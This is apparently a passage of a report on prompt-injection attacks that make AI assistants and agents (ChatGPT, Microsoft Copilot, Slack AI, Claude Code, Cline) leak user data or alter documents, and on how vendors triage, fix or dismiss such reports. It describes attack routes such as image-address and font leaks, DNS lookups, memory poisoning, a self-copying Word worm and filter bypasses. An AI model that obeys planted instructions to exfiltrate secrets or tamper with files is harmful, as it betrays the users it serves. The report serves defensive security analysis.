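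*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this weakness with a system called CaMeL. A model turns the user's request into a short program before any outside text comes in. As the program runs, ordinary software tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a security policy before every tool call. It could therefore block an email containing private data if the recipient's address came from an untrusted document. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and booking travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

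A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the guarantee covers only what the policies cover, and someone has to write those policies. The design suits requests whose steps are clear in advance, but fits poorly when the agent must read something before choosing its next step, as a programmer does with an error message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. When agents keep information between requests, untrusted text from one task can also end up in a later one. *SPA* (2026) extends data tracking across requests and includes a multi-request version of AgentDojo for testing it.

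### A repaired leak and a remaining weakness

These repairs can reasonably be called fixes. Each leak depended on a specific error in ordinary software that engineers could find and correct, such as an expired domain left on a list or a sandbox setting that allowed popups. That prompt injection is unsolved is therefore a poor reason for a company to leave a known exit open.

The repairs also made theft harder. In 2023, one image could carry a user's whole message. Under OpenAI's current rule, an attacker who relies on web addresses needs a set of indexed pages and a model that will open them in the right order. But the rule protects only the features that use it, and Rehberger warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the address check.

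Closing exits doesn't prevent attacks that do harm without sending data out. Radware also used planted instructions to alter medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful medical advice. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot alter the user's new document and copy the instructions into it, so the new document could spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published, and Willison wrote that no mitigation covered the full class of attack.

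Many useful agents also need an exit. A programming agent usually has to download other people's software. Willison imagines a project whose test instructions include running a package that steals all the data it can reach, and he doubts that any version of Claude Code's auto mode could prevent that. If the exit has to stay open, the remaining option is to keep valuable data away from the agent. Rehberger recommends running programming agents in a sandbox without access to the user's home folder or cloud passwords. If an agent needs a password, Willison suggests using one for a test account with a strict spending limit.

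## How companies classify the reports, and what disclosure rules assume

A company can block a route for leaking data with ordinary engineering work, but it does so only if the people who review its incoming reports decide the route needs blocking. In April 2023, two companies received nearly the same report a day apart and decided differently.

### One leak at two companies

Rehberger reported the image leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and the one in ChatGPT to OpenAI on 9 April. Microsoft had a fix in place within 68 days, and Rehberger dates it to May in a 2026 post on Embrace The Red. OpenAI answered "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. OpenAI began restricting images in December, about eight months after the report.

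The lack of a root-cause fix cannot explain the difference, since neither company could stop its model from following planted instructions and both could limit where images came from. The difference may be partly administrative, since in early 2023 OpenAI had no bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Rehberger had to report by email, and he remembers "little traction or appetite" for a fix. This is only his account, although OpenAI did at first describe the behaviour as a feature.

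The leak became more serious while it remained unfixed, because OpenAI was adding plugins to ChatGPT. An image address can carry only a limited amount of text. In September 2023, Rehberger got around this limit by planting an instruction to use any available plugin to document the whole conversation. The plugin stored the result at a web address that an attacker could not have guessed, and ChatGPT then leaked that address through an image. This worked with plugins that made documents, diagrams and videos, and one video showed the user's conversation in its subtitles. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of his findings on 23 September and received only an automated reply.

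### Microsoft's record of patches

Microsoft has assigned CVEs, public identifiers for specific software vulnerabilities, to several Copilot leaks. A CVE normally helps customers work out which update to install. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers often have nothing to install, and the CVE is mainly a public acknowledgement that the flaw was real.

The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click from the user. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past an injection classifier and a link-removing filter, then sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams service that the Content Security Policy allowed. A year later, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) got around the same kind of policy through Bing. Microsoft had fixed the first route but had not removed every other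 trusted service that could forward a request.

SearchLeak's severity rating also depended on the scale. Microsoft rated it critical, but it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale because the victim had to click a link, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. EchoLeak, which needed no click, scored 9.3.

Rehberger found another leak after Copilot began to display small web pages inside the chat. Microsoft's software removed ordinary image tags from these pages, but a page could still request a font from an attacker's server and include stolen text in the font's address. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Microsoft reproduced the leak within a month, paid him a bounty in December 2025 and finished the fix in March 2026.

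The company was not much faster to respond to the other flaws for which researchers have published dates. The security company Varonis found two of them, Reprompt and CoSnitch. Reprompt could steal data from the personal version of Copilot with one click. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself* describes CoSnitch as a similar attack that could also plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory.

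| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat image leak | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | At most 68 days |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| Font leak (CVE-2026-24299) | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | December 2025 | Mid-August 2026 | About 8 months |
| Self-copying Word attack | 6 March 2026 | No full fix after 144 days | – |

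Microsoft tried to stop the Word attack, in which Copilot copies hidden instructions into new documents. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that a redesigned editing feature blocked Håkon Måløy's original wording in April 2026, but a reworded version still worked. Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model on 14 July, and Måløy had bypassed that fix by the next day. His demonstration halved the financial figures in a report without sending any data out, so Microsoft had no outbound channel to block.

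"Fixed" can therefore mean different things within one company's records. Rehberger also showed that a document could plant false entries in Copilot's memory, and Microsoft reported this as fixed in December 2025. He thinks the fix was probably more training and input filtering. If so, the fix made the attack less likely to succeed but still possible.

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, whose team had also found EchoLeak. The malicious email can sit unopened until a user's request makes Copilot retrieve it. The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no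 criminal use.

Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the researchers nevertheless concluded that "too little progress has been made". This is a fair criticism of the product's design, since a stranger's email could still trigger data theft a year after EchoLeak. It is less fair to Microsoft's handling of reports, because the company had closed all three routes before publication. A long list of CVEs also doesn't show that Copilot is less safe than its rivals, because a company that classed the same leaks as intended behaviour would have no CVEs to list for them.

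### Reports that companies turned away

Google fixed the image leak in its chatbot Bard soon after Microsoft fixed Bing Chat. In November 2025, a researcher reported the same kind of leak in Antigravity, Google's new programming tool, and said Google had classed it as "intended behavior". Willison, in *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, notes that Google's bounty page for Antigravity classed attacks through the tool's browser agent differently, listing data theft and the running of an attacker's code as known issues that Google was working to fix but would not pay bounties for.

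"Known issue" is the easier label to defend, because bounties pay for information and a company has little reason to buy what it already has. Anthropic said it didn't pay Ayush Paul for the web_fetch loophole because it already knew about it. But the label only determines who gets paid. Google had already released Antigravity, so its users were exposed while the known issues stayed open. A researcher who expects no reward also has less reason to keep a finding private.

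"Intended behaviour" is a stronger claim, and it can be true of each part of a product but not of the combination. In August 2024, PromptArmor reported that an attacker could post instructions in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack. When a colleague later asked Slack's AI about a secret stored in a private channel, the AI could reply with a link that sent the secret to the attacker when clicked. Slack replied that members can search every public channel and that this was intended. Its reply accurately described how the instructions reached the AI but did not address how the secret got out. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack said it had deployed a patch.

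Other companies have also changed their minds. Notion, which makes note-sharing software, closed a PromptArmor report about its AI assistant as "Not Applicable", then fixed the leak after publication. In October 2025, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report about data theft through Claude's file service as out of scope. Days later, it told him that such reports were in scope and that it had closed his by mistake. xAI questioned Rehberger for weeks about the leaks he had found in its chatbot Grok, then closed all of his reports as "Informational".

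These reversals suggest that some of the first decisions were errors, since nobody had made a technical breakthrough in the meantime. They don't show how common such errors are, because researchers mostly write about the rejections they think were wrong.

### Reasons for leaving a leak open

Companies have defensible reasons for not treating every successful injection as a bug. If no one can stop a model from obeying planted text, a company learns nothing new from a report that only shows the model doing so. Such reports would differ only in wording, and engineers could not permanently resolve any of them.

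Joseph Thacker, a security researcher who earns bounties for finding flaws in AI products, accepts much of this. He argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that injection is usually how an attack gets in, and that in about 95% of cases (his impression, not a count) the actual flaw is what the application lets the model do next. He imagines an assistant that reads email. A planted message could make it leak a summary by loading an outside image, sending an email, or opening a web address. All three attacks begin with nearly the same text, but blocking outside images stops only the first.

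Thacker therefore advises researchers to name the specific flaw in a report, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". He complains that companies have rejected separate flaws as duplicates because each report mentioned prompt injection. He has a financial interest, since a duplicate usually earns nothing, but the complaint is valid regardless, because closing one report as a duplicate of another leaves a flaw unfixed if the two need different repairs.

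Thacker makes an exception for systems whose product is their judgement, where he would call injection a vulnerability in its own right. For example, an attacker might write text into security logs telling the AI analyst that reads them to ignore a break-in. The harm is the missing alert, which no rule about outgoing data would prevent. The Word attack seems to belong in the same group, because altering text is what the user wants Copilot to do.

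Some of Thacker's remedies are weaker than they look because they rely on the user to approve each email or web request. Anthropic tested this kind of safeguard on 1,053 paid developers by replacing one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for automatic checks, and people may pay more attention to a question they rarely see. Still, an approval button probably prevents exfiltration less reliably than blocking the request.

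Companies may also decline to act because the fix would remove something people want. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone" and reduces functionality. The problem is most acute for programming agents, which are useful largely because they can run commands and download software. This reason is sound when a company has considered narrower controls and tells its users what risk remains. It does not justify continuing to load images from strangers' servers, which most users would never miss.

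Rehberger worries that companies that live with such risks for years will get used to them. In a December 2025 essay, he borrowed the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain how NASA came to accept warning signs before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation ignores a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and ignoring the rule becomes normal. Rehberger thinks AI companies likewise "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

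The absence of known attacks is some evidence that the risk is low, and the newest models resist injection much better than those of 2023. But that absence is weaker evidence if thefts would go unnoticed. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, which a customer's security staff would search after an incident. If a company doesn't record such changes, never having seen a malicious one is weak evidence that none occurred.

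### What a deadline assumes

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately and publish after the company fixes it or after a set period, often 90 days. The arrangement assumes that the company can produce a patch, and that users are safer if attackers do not learn about the flaw before then. The deadline is meant to stop the company from delaying indefinitely.

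ReLeak fits this model well. Its flaws had specific repairs, and Microsoft made them before publication, so the published details gave attackers little they could still use. The Word attack does not fit, because after Måløy had waited 144 days, two attempted fixes had failed and there was no sign that a third would work better. He argued that keeping quiet would have left users just as exposed, while a warning would let organisations take precautions. He described the attack in detail but withheld the exact wording.

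Users can take only limited precautions. Måløy advises Microsoft's customers to treat every outside document as untrusted and to check what Copilot has written, which removes some of the reason for using Copilot. But publication can also prompt customers to make a repair that only they can make. His separate findings about Outlook (CVE-2026-55145) included a way to make Copilot put internal material into replies to an attacker. Microsoft's fix works only if an organisation has switched on a setting that labels external senders.

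In August 2025, Rehberger tested the deadline model on a larger scale with his "Month of AI Bugs", publishing one report a day. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the first 15, which covered products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's programming agent Jules. Claude Code could leak data through commands such as ping, which it could run without asking the user. These commands look up a domain name, and the attacker's name server can record the lookup, including any data written into the name.

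Some companies had fixed their flaws by the time Rehberger published. Cursor's image leak and a way to take over a computer through GitHub Copilot both had CVEs. In many other cases, 90 or 120 days had passed without a fix. Rehberger wrote that he published so users could "take steps to protect themselves and make informed risk decisions". Willison thought most of the unfixed flaws could not be fixed without badly damaging the product, and called some of the systems "simply insecure as designed".

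For those products, a longer deadline probably would not have helped, because the companies were not working on a patch. Publication at least let customers decide not to give the agent a valuable password. Rehberger reports that, around the time of the series, OpenAI strengthened its address check and blocked the first attack in the series, which targeted ChatGPT's chat history. The timing suggests that publication also helped bring about these repairs, though OpenAI may have already planned them.

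In the case of the programming agent Cline, a slow response preceded a real compromise. Cline's developers used Claude Code to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Anyone could file a report, and its title became part of Claude Code's instructions. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a title could make Claude Code install a package that would run an attacker's code.

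The sorting process had no access to the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of downloaded files with the nightly release process, which did. An attacker could put malicious files in the shared store and steal the passwords when the release process loaded them. Khan reported this privately, but Cline did not deal with the report promptly. An anonymous attacker then published a version of Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. That version did nothing worse, and Cline withdrew it.

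Every step after the planted title had an ordinary fix that didn't require solving prompt injection. Cline could have stopped the sorting agent from running commands, or given the two processes separate storage.
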